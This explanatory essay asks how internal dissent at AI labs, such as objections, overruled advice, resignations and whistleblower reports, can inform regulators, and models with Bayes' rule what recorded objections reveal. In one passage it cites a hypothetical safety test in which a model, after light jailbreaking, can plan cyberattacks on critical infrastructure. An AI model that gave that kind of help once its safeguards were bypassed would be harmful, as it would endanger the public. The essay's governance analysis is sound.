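# Internal dissent at AI labs as information for external overseers

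## Who decides at an AI lab, who objects and who oversees

Internal dissent at an AI lab is disagreement by the company's staff, advisers or directors with one of its decisions. The disputes that concern outsiders most are about safety, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release or whether a safeguard will hold. Any organisation that makes hard technical judgments has disputes like these. An overseer is anyone outside management with a duty or mandate to check the lab: a regulator, a legislature, a court or an outside evaluator. The disputes matter to overseers because they have few other ways to find out how firm the company's conclusions are.

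The people who know most about a model's risks work for the company that the overseer has to judge. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state policy group, the leading labs hold "the most holistic information" about what their models can do and what could go wrong. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who built a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. The California group compared the position of AI labs with that of tobacco companies, which confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research but publicly stressed doubt.

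The comparison with tobacco companies is limited, because they hid something they knew, whereas the evidence at an AI lab is often ambiguous and competent colleagues can read the same test results differently. Official documents usually give one agreed conclusion, so their readers would seldom learn of such disagreement. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company documents its justification for considering a model's risks acceptable, but the framework describes no step for recording an objection. An outsider cannot tell from such documents whether everyone agreed or nearly half the experts thought the release was a mistake.

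### One release decision, step by step

A hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold illustrates where disagreement can arise. A company trains a model that beats its competitors on many benchmarks. A routine internal safety test then shows that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting to get around its safeguards), the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Rivals have just released new models, and the company is under intense pressure to respond.

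Labs differ in titles and details, but a decision like this one typically passes through four sets of hands: an evaluation team, a safety advisory group, the executives and a committee of the board. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a published instance of the last three. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends, its leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. (OpenAI's rules are changing. In August 2026 the company called the original 2023 version obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.)

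**The evaluation team** runs the tests and writes up the results. Its members disagree mostly about facts. One tester may think the team stopped probing too early and that a determined attacker would get more out of the model. Another may think the simulated network was too easy a target. The team has to settle on a finding for the write-up, and may put the losing view in a footnote or leave it out.

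**The safety advisory group** reads the write-up and asks whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough. At OpenAI, the group can approve deployment, request more evaluation or request stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Members who agree on every test result can still disagree about how much risk is tolerable. If the group sends up a single recommendation, the executives may hear only the majority's view.

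**The executives** decide. If they release despite the group's request for a delay, the result is overruled advice, meaning that the decision-maker declined to follow a recommendation from a body set up to advise on risk. This carries a different weight from one employee's objection because giving that advice is the body's job. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. A group with a veto would no longer produce overruled advice, but its members would face the pressure to release instead of the executives.

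**The board committee** reviews what the executives did, sometimes after the fact. Directors can object too, but they work largely from material that management prepares. If the tester's doubt was left out at the first step and the advisory group's minority view at the second, directors lack the information they need to object.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a set of proposals for a government-run effort to build human-level AI, starts from the same observation, that technical teams will usually be the first to know of an emerging risk. In the chain above, their doubts can be lost in any of up to three rounds of summary before they reach the board, and in another before they reach anyone outside the lab.

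### The forms disagreement takes

People who disagree with a decision can express it in several ways, and an overseer gets something different from each.

| Form | Who writes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Members of an advisory group or board | At the decision | Those present, and readers of the minutes if someone keeps a tally |
| Written objection | An employee or adviser, alone or with a few others | Before or at the decision | The managers or panel who receive it |
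| Overruled advice | The advisory group writes the advice; executives may write down why they declined it | At the decision | Executives, and the board committee if they pass it on |
| Minority board statement | Directors who lost a vote | At the decision or soon after | The board, unless the company or the directors publish it |
| Resignation | The person leaving | Often weeks or months later | Colleagues, and the public if the person speaks out |
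| Open letter | Current and former staff together | Often long after any single decision | Everyone |
| Whistleblower report | A current or former employee | At any time | The official or manager who receives it, usually in confidence |

Recorded dissent is a disagreement with a decision that the dissenter put in writing at the time, with reasons. Only some of the entries in this table qualify. A written objection does, as does a minority statement if the directors write it promptly and explain their reasons. A vote count alone does not, because it omits the reasons. Overruled advice qualifies only if the advisers wrote down why they wanted something else.

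The US government has established examples of how to handle written objections. The State Department has a channel for staff who disagree with foreign policy and cannot get a hearing through normal routes. Under the rules in the U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (1998), staff can send a message without anyone's clearance. The policy planning staff must pass it at once to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials, acknowledge it within two working days, and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Sixty working days is twelve weeks, and an AI lab could release the disputed model in that time, before the objector got an answer.

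Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only pass dissent on to leaders from channels meant to resolve it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a channel for resolving dissent, in which three people review the case, ideally people with expertise in the issue and from outside the objector's chain of command. A surrogate can represent an objector who wants to stay anonymous, and the objector can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse favours this model for AI because the most consequential disputes are likely to be technical. The model would also leave a better paper trail, because it would include a finding by people with less stake in the outcome as well as the objection and management's answer.

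None of this gets the information outside the organization. The State Department's rules forbid staff to share a message's contents or its author's name beyond a short list of officials, and staff who do so can be disciplined. This secrecy protects the author, but it also means that a channel can work as designed without telling an overseer anything.

Resignations and open letters do become public, but they usually contain much less information. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the public learned that disagreements had reached a breaking point and that Leike thought safety had taken second place, according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024). Leike was well placed to make this serious charge, but it concerns the company's priorities more than any one decision. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google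 DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism and to let staff take concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. A regulator reading the letter in 2024 would have had good reason to worry, but would not have known which test to ask about, because the letter does not mention any disputed release.

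### Dissent and reports of lawbreaking

Public discussion tends to treat everyone who speaks up as a whistleblower. The word is broad in everyday use, and a definition in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices". Its legal meaning is narrower, which matters here because dissent is a judgment that a decision is wrong, and a wrong decision can be lawful.

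In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company releases its model with safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. The misrepresentation is the sort of thing a whistleblower reports, and an investigator can check it by comparing the public statement with the test results. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that false statements about catastrophic risk can now breach California's SB 53. But the executives may sincerely believe that the safeguards will hold, and an employee who says otherwise is disputing a forecast.

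US law for federal employees distinguishes policy disagreement from reports of wrongdoing. U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302* forbids retaliation for certain disclosures, but a communication about a lawful, discretionary policy decision does not count as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or another listed wrong. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the appeals court that hears these cases said that the Whistleblower Protection Act "is not a weapon in arguments over policy", a line that a later opinion on FindLaw repeats. The State Department likewise directs its staff's disagreements over policy to the Dissent Channel and their allegations of lawbreaking, fraud or mismanagement to the Inspector General.

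There are good reasons to treat reports of lawbreaking differently from dissent. An investigator can check a report of lawbreaking by comparing the conduct with the rule, which also makes rewards workable. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, by Bullock and Arnold's count. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that financial rewards, anonymity and protection would make an AI whistleblower programme more effective at uncovering broken rules. Paying for dissent in the same way would not make sense, because it would mostly encourage more disagreement.

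The federal statute also protects disclosures an employee makes orally or long after the events. That is fair to someone facing retaliation, but it is the wrong standard for an overseer trying to learn from dissent, because an objection made before anyone knew how the release would turn out is far more informative than one remembered afterwards.

U.S. federal employees are protected when they disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone broke a law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would extend a similar test to AI workers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the bill was still a proposal as of August 2026 and that most state laws covered only reports of legal violations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments*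 (2025) calls for protecting anyone who discloses a public-safety risk, even if the company has followed its own policies.

A danger test would help the employee who has seen the cyberattack results more than it would help a colleague who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that the safeguards fail. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to prove when experts disagree so much about AI risk, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the Senate bill would probably not cover fears of highly speculative harm. Much of the disagreement inside a lab probably concerns uncertain risks like these. Whistleblower law is worth having for the people it covers, but it was designed to expose wrongdoing, so an overseer who relies on it alone will miss most ordinary professional doubt.

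### What each overseer can do with a disagreement

Regulators have the most direct use for information about internal dissent. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, the Attorney General can receive whistleblower disclosures, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, the European AI Office receives incident reports and can request information and access to models. A regulator who knows that two specialists disputed a company's cyber tests can ask for those tests first. This is especially useful when the regulator has only a handful of engineers to review the work of hundreds.

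Legislators can call witnesses, publish what they hear and change the law, but they rarely act in time to affect a release planned for next month. A pattern of objections across several labs is more useful to them than any single dispute.

Courts act later still, because they need a case, which normally means that someone has already suffered harm or retaliation. In the tobacco litigation, internal research eventually became evidence, but the main settlement came in 1998, more than four decades after the companies began funding public doubt about the harms of smoking. A record of dissent is powerful in court because it can help show what the company knew and when, and companies know this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a review may help to establish negligence if it reveals that a company knew of harms and did not respond adequately. That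 risk gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer that nobody write the objection down.

Outside evaluators test models and examine a company's safety claims. One such evaluator is the research organisation METR, which published Kodama and Chen's guide. Evaluators can repeat a disputed experiment, which a court or legislature usually cannot do. If the company cooperates, they can also interview staff privately or run anonymous surveys. They generally depend on that cooperation and have no power to stop a release.

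These overseers need different information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes giving the public high-level summaries of internal governance, and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail through secure channels. Outsiders currently know more about a lab's decision-making chain than about the information that passes along it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 75% for publicly describing its governance structure and 10% for its commitments to share information with industry peers and governments.

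### Reliable and legible

For an overseer to act on dissent, it has to be reliable and it has to be legible.

Dissent is reliable if it tracks real problems and is hard to fake or suppress. An adviser's objections don't track real problems if the adviser objects to every release. An employee can fake dissent by presenting a grievance as a safety concern, and a company can fake it by displaying a few mild objections to look open-minded. Suppression is harder to spot, because a lack of recorded objections could mean either that everyone agrees or that nobody dares to disagree.

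Dissent is legible if an outsider can tell what was in dispute, who disagreed and how strongly. A regulator can learn almost nothing from "Some staff raised concerns", but could follow up on "Two of the nine advisers, both cyber specialists, judged the safeguards inadequate and asked for a three-week delay".

A form of dissent can be credible but hard to interpret, or the reverse. Few people resign for show, because they lose a salary and perhaps a fortune in shares, but overseers can barely interpret a resignation without an explanation. A published tally of votes is easy to read but may be worthless if the executives choose the voters.

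The two aims also conflict over names. An overseer wants to know who objected, but the objector may stay silent if their name goes on the file. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of surrogates suggests a partial solution, since a regulator mostly needs to know the objector's expertise and closeness to the work, and can often do without the name. On a team of four, though, a job title is enough to identify the objector.

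## How much a recorded objection should change an outsider's mind

Suppose a regulator learns that one reviewer on a lab's safety panel objected to a release. The regulator should worry more than before, but how much more depends on how often that reviewer objects when nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false, so that a 5% chance becomes odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then:

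new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if there is a serious problem than if there is none. List (2004) points out in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that evidence multiplies the odds by this ratio, whatever the initial odds were. Two overseers who trust a lab to very different degrees can therefore agree on how much an objection should change the odds.

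### One reviewer

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of releases have a serious problem, and that a reviewer objects to 60% of the releases that have one and 15% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of an objection is then 60/15, or 4. An objection therefore raises the odds of a serious problem from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of about 17%.

The same result comes from counting cases. Out of 2,000 releases, 100 have a serious problem, and the reviewer objects to 60 of those. The other 1,900 are fine, but the reviewer objects to 285 of them. So 60 of the 345 objections, about one in six, point to a real problem. That is plenty to justify asking for the test results, but probably too little to block a release unless the harm would be very large.

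If the reviewer raises no objection, the ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47, which roughly halves the chance of a serious problem, to about 2.4%. This assumes that the reviewer felt free to object.

Now suppose that reviewers fear for their careers and write down only a fifth of the objections they would otherwise make.

| | Objects if there is a problem | Objects if there is none | Chance of a problem after an objection | Chance after silence |
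|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 60% | 15% | 17% | 2.4% |
| Afraid | 12% | 3% | 17% | 4.6% |

An objection is as strong a piece of evidence as before, because fear reduced the rate of objections by the same factor whether or not there was a problem. The regulator now learns little from silence. A frightened reviewer stays quiet 88% of the time when there is a problem and 97% of the time when there is none, so after silence the regulator's estimate remains close to the original 5%. With still more fear, both figures approach 100% and silence loses what information it had left, while an objection is still four times as likely when there is a problem as when there is none.

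Fear may not reduce both rates equally. If managers discourage objections most when the problem is real, the rates might be 12% with a real problem and 6% without one, and an objection would raise the chance of a problem only to about 10%. If fear mainly deters half-hearted objections, the rates might be 12% and 1%, and an objection would raise the chance to 39%. The second pattern seems more likely where the penalty for speaking is mild, because people object mainly when they are sure. The first seems more likely where a company wants to hide a problem.

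An overseer can worsen the fear of retaliation by how it responds to objections. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* models an authority that relies on a monitor's messages to catch a misbehaving agent, who can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the authority steps in. If the authority reacts strongly to every message, the agent can work out from its interventions whom to threaten, and communication stops. Similarly, a regulator who visibly acted on every objection from a small team might soon stop receiving them.

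*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much people hold back. According to VoxDev, the experiment surveyed 2,245 workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh about their direct supervisors and assigned them at random to a survey method. Asked directly, 1.5% reported physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. In the other method, the system automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so nobody could tell whether a given worker had really complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and reports of sexual harassment by 271%. Direct questions therefore produced only about a quarter of the reports that workers would make with this protection, which is not far from the fifth in the example. Harassment by a supervisor differs from a doubtful test result, and the gap at an AI lab could be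 smaller or larger.

### Several reviewers

A panel adds the complication that some members object while others don't, and both facts count. Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer objects if there is a serious problem and *b* the chance if there is none. If *k* out of *n* reviewers object, and each judges independently, then:

likelihood ratio = (a/b)ᵏ × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The first part multiplies in the objections and the second part the silences. List derives the same formula for jurors whose two kinds of error are not equally common. With the rates from the example, a panel of seven gives these results:

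| Objections out of seven | Chance of a serious problem, reviewers free to speak | Chance, reviewers afraid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 34% |
| 3 | 14% | 70% |
| 4 | 58% | 91% |

Two objections on the open panel lower the chance of a serious problem from 5% to about 2%, because two is closer to the number expected without such a problem. About four of the seven members would object if there were a serious problem, and about one would if there were none. At these rates, the chance rises above 5% only when more than about 35% of the panel objects.

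On the frightened panel, the same two objections raise the chance to about 34%, because the silence of the other five people is hardly reassuring. A regulator who doesn't know which kind of panel this is can't tell whether two objections out of seven should raise or lower their concern.

A count of objections therefore means nothing on its own. Three objections raise the chance that the release is dangerous to 77% if the panel had three members and to 14% if it had seven, but lower it to 0.4% if it had twelve. The panel's usual rate of objection matters just as much. If three of seven members object on an argumentative panel, where members object to 30% of sound releases and 60% of dangerous ones, the chance ends up at about 4%, slightly below where it started. On a quiet panel of the same size, where members object to 5% of sound releases and 30% of dangerous ones, three objections raise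 it to 77%.

Vague reports are even less informative. A regulator who hears only that "at least one" of the seven open reviewers objected should raise the probability of a serious problem from 5% to about 7%, because at least one of the seven objects to 68% of releases that have nothing seriously wrong with them.

The size of the panel matters as well as the margin between the two sides. List shows this for people like the reviewers in the example, who miss 40% of serious problems but raise false alarms on only 15% of sound releases. Only the margin would count if they were equally good at recognising both, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed for jurors judging guilt and innocence. In List's illustration of that case, a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 instead of 12. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem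 for Unknown Juror Competence*, similarly conclude that size matters when nobody knows the jurors' reliability in advance, as is usually the case for an outsider looking at a lab.

A few years of records would show fairly well how often a panel objects to sound releases, since most releases presumably have no serious problem. Estimating how often reviewers catch serious problems is harder because such problems are rare. It requires either a long history or data from a field such as drug approval, where advisers have voted on many products with known outcomes.

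### Reviewers who are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each reviewer judged alone. If two reviewers judge alone and both object, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16 and the chance of a serious problem rises to about 46%. If the second copied the first, the chance stays at 17%. If the second copies half the time and otherwise judges alone, two objections raise the chance to only about 23%.

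Copying inflates agreement in the same way. If six members of a panel follow a senior colleague who has no objection, the regulator has only one independent opinion, and the chance of a problem is 2.4% instead of the 0.03% it would be if everyone had judged independently. Voting with earlier or more senior voters instead of on one's own judgment is called herding. A final tally doesn't show it, but a record of what each person thought before the discussion would.

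Reviewers can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, observe that jurors, like many expert panels, share one body of evidence. Because they interpret it independently, adding jurors removes only errors of interpretation. The chance that the majority is right approaches, but does not exceed, the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

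Members of an AI lab's safety panel often read the same write-up from the evaluation team, so their agreement can't provide more evidence than the test results it describes. Suppose about 5% of releases have a serious problem, and the tests look clean for one in five of those and for every release without one. When the tests look clean, the chance of a serious problem is still about 1%, no matter how many people read the write-up perfectly and approve the release. The overseer would learn more from one tester who had run a separate attack on the model than from ten more signatures on the write-up.

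Shared pressure can also make unanimous agreement weaker evidence as more people join it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this for police line-ups. It assumes even odds of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up was so biased that witnesses would usually pick the suspect, guilty or not. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three, because people make mistakes and perfect agreement among many of them starts to suggest bias. The paper connects this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit.

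The same reasoning applies to a panel that unanimously approves a release. Suppose there is a 5% chance that management has made it clear that nobody may object. If none of seven reviewers objects, the chance of a serious problem is about 0.8%, compared with 0.03% if the panel were known to be free to object. If none of twenty reviewers objects, the chance is higher, at about 2.9%. A free panel of twenty would nearly always include somebody who objected, so unanimous approval is a reason to suspect that the reviewers were not free to object.

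### Who objects, and about what

Unlike the reviewers in the example, real reviewers differ in how readily they object. If a reviewer objects to 95% of dangerous releases and 90% of sound ones, an objection raises the chance that a release is dangerous from 5% to only 5.3%. The same reviewer's failure to object is more informative, because it is twice as likely when the release is sound and so halves the odds of a problem. If another reviewer objects to 30% of dangerous releases and 1% of sound ones, a single objection raises the chance from 5% to 61%. An overseer can tell these two reviewers apart only by seeing their past objections, or at least how many they raised and how many releases they reviewed.

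Expertise works the same way, and it can matter more than the number of objectors. Suppose the dispute is about cyberattacks and the panel has one specialist, who objects to 70% of dangerous releases and 7% of sound ones, and six generalists, who each object to 30% and 20%. If only the specialist objects, the chance of a serious problem rises to about 19%. If three generalists object and the specialist doesn't, the chance falls to about 4%. A regulator who only counted objections would find the second case more alarming, so the regulator also needs to know the objectors' fields.

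These calculations also depend on there being a fact for the reviewers to be right or wrong about, and there may be no such fact when they dispute how much risk is tolerable. List notes that it is unclear whether some decisions have a correct answer for a vote to track, and that other considerations, such as protecting minorities, may then justify a voting rule. An objection about how much risk is tolerable has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since the reviewer would have made it whether or not this particular model was dangerous.

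Objections about acceptable risk are worth keeping because they show a regulator that the company is deciding how much risk the public should bear, a question on which its executives have no special expertise. But mixing them with objections about facts makes an unlabelled objection weaker evidence of a problem. If each reviewer also has a 20% chance of objecting on grounds of acceptable risk, whether or not the model has a serious problem, the likelihood ratio of an unlabelled objection falls from 4 to about 2, and the chance of a serious problem after one objection falls from 17% to 10%. Asking objectors to record whether they dispute the test results or the tolerable level of risk would recover the lost information.

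### Whether more objections mean a worse company

An overseer can't tell which of two labs is more dangerous from the number of recorded objections alone. If one lab records forty a year and the other records four, the first may be more dangerous, or its staff may just feel more able to write their objections down.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from ordinary companies' whistleblowing hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms, obtained from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. The data included the type of problem reported and how management handled it, but not the reporter's text or identity. In the paper's regressions, firms with more internal reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government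 fines, and smaller amounts at stake. This is the expected result if reports mainly help managers fix problems early. If reports mainly reflected the number of problems, those firms should have faced more lawsuits and fines.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers' summary of an earlier draft, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Firms whose use of their internal whistleblowing systems was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, as did companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings management.

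These are correlations, and a well-run company might both promote its hotline and stay out of court for reasons the regressions don't capture. The reports also differ greatly from technical dissent. About 55% concerned human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% concerned workplace safety, and less than 1% concerned accounting. So the study is decent evidence against treating a high count of reports as a sign of danger, and weaker evidence that more objections would make an AI lab safer.

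English hospitals provide a harder test because the outcome is death instead of litigation. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, compared hospitals' rates of reported safety incidents with their risk-adjusted mortality and found practically no relation (a correlation of −0.01). Reporting was somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged it, and somewhat lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents. On this evidence, a high rate is a weak sign of a climate in which people speak up, but Howell and colleagues advise against using it to judge a hospital's safety.

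An objection should increase concern about a release, even though a lab with more objections can be the safer one. Suppose 5% of releases have a serious problem at a lab where reviewers speak openly, and 10% do at a lab where they are afraid to. With the rates used earlier, reviewers would object in about 17 of every 100 reviews at the first lab and about 4 at the second, although serious problems are twice as common at the second. The number of objections depends on both how common problems are and how willing reviewers are to speak, and willingness can easily vary more between companies. Within one lab whose habits are known and stable, a new objection still has its full likelihood ratio of 4.

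Regulators already have to interpret counts of internal disclosures. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies and found that 22% had received no whistleblower disclosures in a year, including six with more than 2,500 employees. Companies with more mature programmes generally had higher disclosure rates. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, the median was 0.45 disclosures per 100 employees at those with a dedicated web page for reporting and 0.25 at those without one. ASIC accepts that a company can have no disclosures for harmless reasons, such as settling issues early through other channels, but it tells companies with few or none to question whether their programme works. Rates also vary by industry, with a median of 1.40 per 100 employees in mining and 0.12 in healthcare and social assistance, so a regulator would need figures from comparable firms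 before calling any count low.

An absence of recorded objections may even mean that the channel is broken. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes sent reports of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms to test whether their hotlines worked. If employees can't get through, silence is equally likely whether or not there is a problem, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Companies can also keep the number of reports at zero on purpose. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many executive teams had a stated goal of receiving no reports. According to an article on NAVEX's website, this is easy to achieve by not telling employees about the reporting system or not making them comfortable using it. If a regulator treated the AI lab with the fewest recorded objections as the safest, other labs would have a reason to discourage reports too.

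## Why people voice or withhold disagreement

A reviewer who doubts that a model is safe still has to decide whether to put the doubt in writing. As a rough rule, the reviewer will object if

p × V + q × R > C

Here *p* is the chance that the objection changes the decision, and *V* is how much the reviewer cares about changing it. The variable *q* is the chance that the release goes wrong and somebody later checks who approved it, and *R* is the value of having objected on record. *C* is what the reviewer stands to lose by objecting, in career, money and standing.

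If everyone knows that the executives will release the model on Thursday regardless of what the panel writes, *p*, the chance that an objection changes the decision, is close to zero, and a worried reviewer may not bother to object. Reviewers on a large panel may also stay silent because each expects someone else to object. When people stand to lose more by objecting, fewer raise half-hearted objections, but those who can't bear the loss are also deterred. Where shares make up much of the staff's pay, the objectors may be people who have already sold theirs or were planning to leave.

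A reviewer who wants to be on record has a reason to write an objection even if nobody will act on it. This is somewhat useful to an overseer, but a mild reservation is easy to write, and a reviewer who attaches one to every release will look wise whenever a release goes wrong. An overseer can learn almost nothing from reservations written for this purpose.

Outsiders can rarely measure how reluctant people inside a company are to object. They can estimate this for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because its staff kept transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings. Nineteen officials take part in the discussions, and twelve of them vote. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) worked out which interest rate each participant wanted at 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. Even strong disagreement seldom led to a formal dissent. A member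 who wanted a rate a full percentage point away from the committee's choice was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent than one who agreed with it.

Members who dissented lost influence, with each dissent in the previous four meetings reducing the weight of that member's preference in the committee's decision by almost 20%. Howes and colleagues think the chair may have been punishing dissenters. They also suggest that members may dissent only when they can see the committee moving away from them, in which case they would have lost influence anyway. The chair's identity affected whether members dissented more than the size of the disagreement did. Members were almost 12 percentage points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin, and about 5 points more likely under Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan. If AI labs are similar, a change of chief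 executive could alter the number of objections without any change in the models' safety.

Votes also concealed most of the disagreement. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) reports an official dissent rate of 7.5% under Greenspan, but when members discussed the short-term interest rate, they disagreed about 30% of the time. An overseer who saw only the votes would have thought the committee far more united than it was.

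### Why experts show a united front

Economists have modeled experts who want to make the right decision but also want to look competent. The models explain why such experts might hide a disagreement even if nobody threatens them.

In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) consider a committee that must choose between a conventional and an unconventional decision. Each member has some private information, and outsiders don't know how good it is. The members share what they know and then vote. Outsiders can't check whether the decision was right, so they judge the members by how the committee behaves. Able people tend to agree because they see the same truth, while less able people make different mistakes, so disagreement makes everyone involved look less able.

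A simplified example with two reviewers shows the size of this effect. Suppose each is equally likely to be able or weak, and that able reviewers always read the evidence correctly while weak ones guess. If an outsider learns that the two agreed, the chance that a given reviewer is able rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagreed, it falls to 33%. The outsider can't tell which reviewer was right, so disagreement hurts both reputations equally, and both reviewers would rather settle the argument in private and present a single view.

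This incentive disappears if the outsider later learns the truth. A reviewer who was right then has a 67% chance of being able, whether or not the colleague agreed, and a reviewer who was wrong has a 0% chance. Safety decisions at AI labs are often closer to the case where nobody learns the truth. A model with a serious weakness may never meet an attacker who exploits it, and if the panel delays a release, nobody sees what would have happened without the delay.

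The model also implies that concern for reputation makes unconventional decisions more attractive. A committee usually takes an unconventional step only when its members' information agrees, so an unconventional decision makes them look able. At a lab where release is the norm, this would push a panel towards delaying release, so a united front does not necessarily favour management.

A single adviser can face a similar pressure to conform. *Transparency & Deliberation* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) builds on a model Prat published in 2005, in which an employer judges an adviser who doesn't know their own ability. Suppose nine releases in ten are sound, able advisers are always right, and weak advisers are right 70% of the time. If all of them report honestly, able advisers recommend delay for 10% of releases and weak ones for 34%, because weak advisers raise many false alarms. With equal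 numbers of each, an adviser who recommends delay has a 23% chance of being able, against 58% for one who recommends release. An adviser who wants to look able will therefore recommend release whatever the tests suggest.

In Prat's model, the harm comes when the employer sees the adviser's recommendation but not its consequences. An employer who never sees the recommendation can't hold it against the adviser, and if the employer sees both the recommendation and how the release turned out, the adviser can get credit for a correct warning.

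Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, reaches a different result by assuming that members know how good their own information is. If votes are public, a confident member can show ability by voting against what everyone expects, since a weak member would be less likely to risk it. Public voting therefore produces more dissent, some of it for show. If votes are secret and the public learns only the decision, members lean towards the side the voting rule favours. For instance, if a reform needs a large majority to pass, members vote against it more often. Levy also finds that secret voting can produce better decisions than public voting if the committee has the right voting rule.

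The models' conclusions about publicity differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what experts know of their own ability. Each assumption probably holds for some people at an AI lab. A tester who has broken a safeguard knows that the finding is solid and may be glad to have it published. A colleague forecasting how criminals will use a new capability has little experience to go on and is more likely to go along with the group.

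### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

In October 1993 most members of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee learned that transcripts of their private discussions existed. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had kept the typed transcripts after recording over the tapes. Chairman Alan Greenspan had argued that publishing a verbatim record would stifle discussion. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the existing transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings. Because the change came as a surprise, researchers can compare how the same people talked before and after they expected the public to read their words.

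Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee between 1989 and 1997. They measured whether members voiced disagreement with the chair's proposal, which is more informative than the nearly unanimous votes. Members voiced disagreement less often after the Federal Reserve decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of the meetings.

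A later study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), estimated the size of the drop using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It counted a disagreement whenever a member wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Afterwards, disagreement was about 10 percentage points lower for governors and 4 points lower for regional presidents. Part of this drop may have come from economic changes that the statistical controls missed, since members have less to argue about in calm times.

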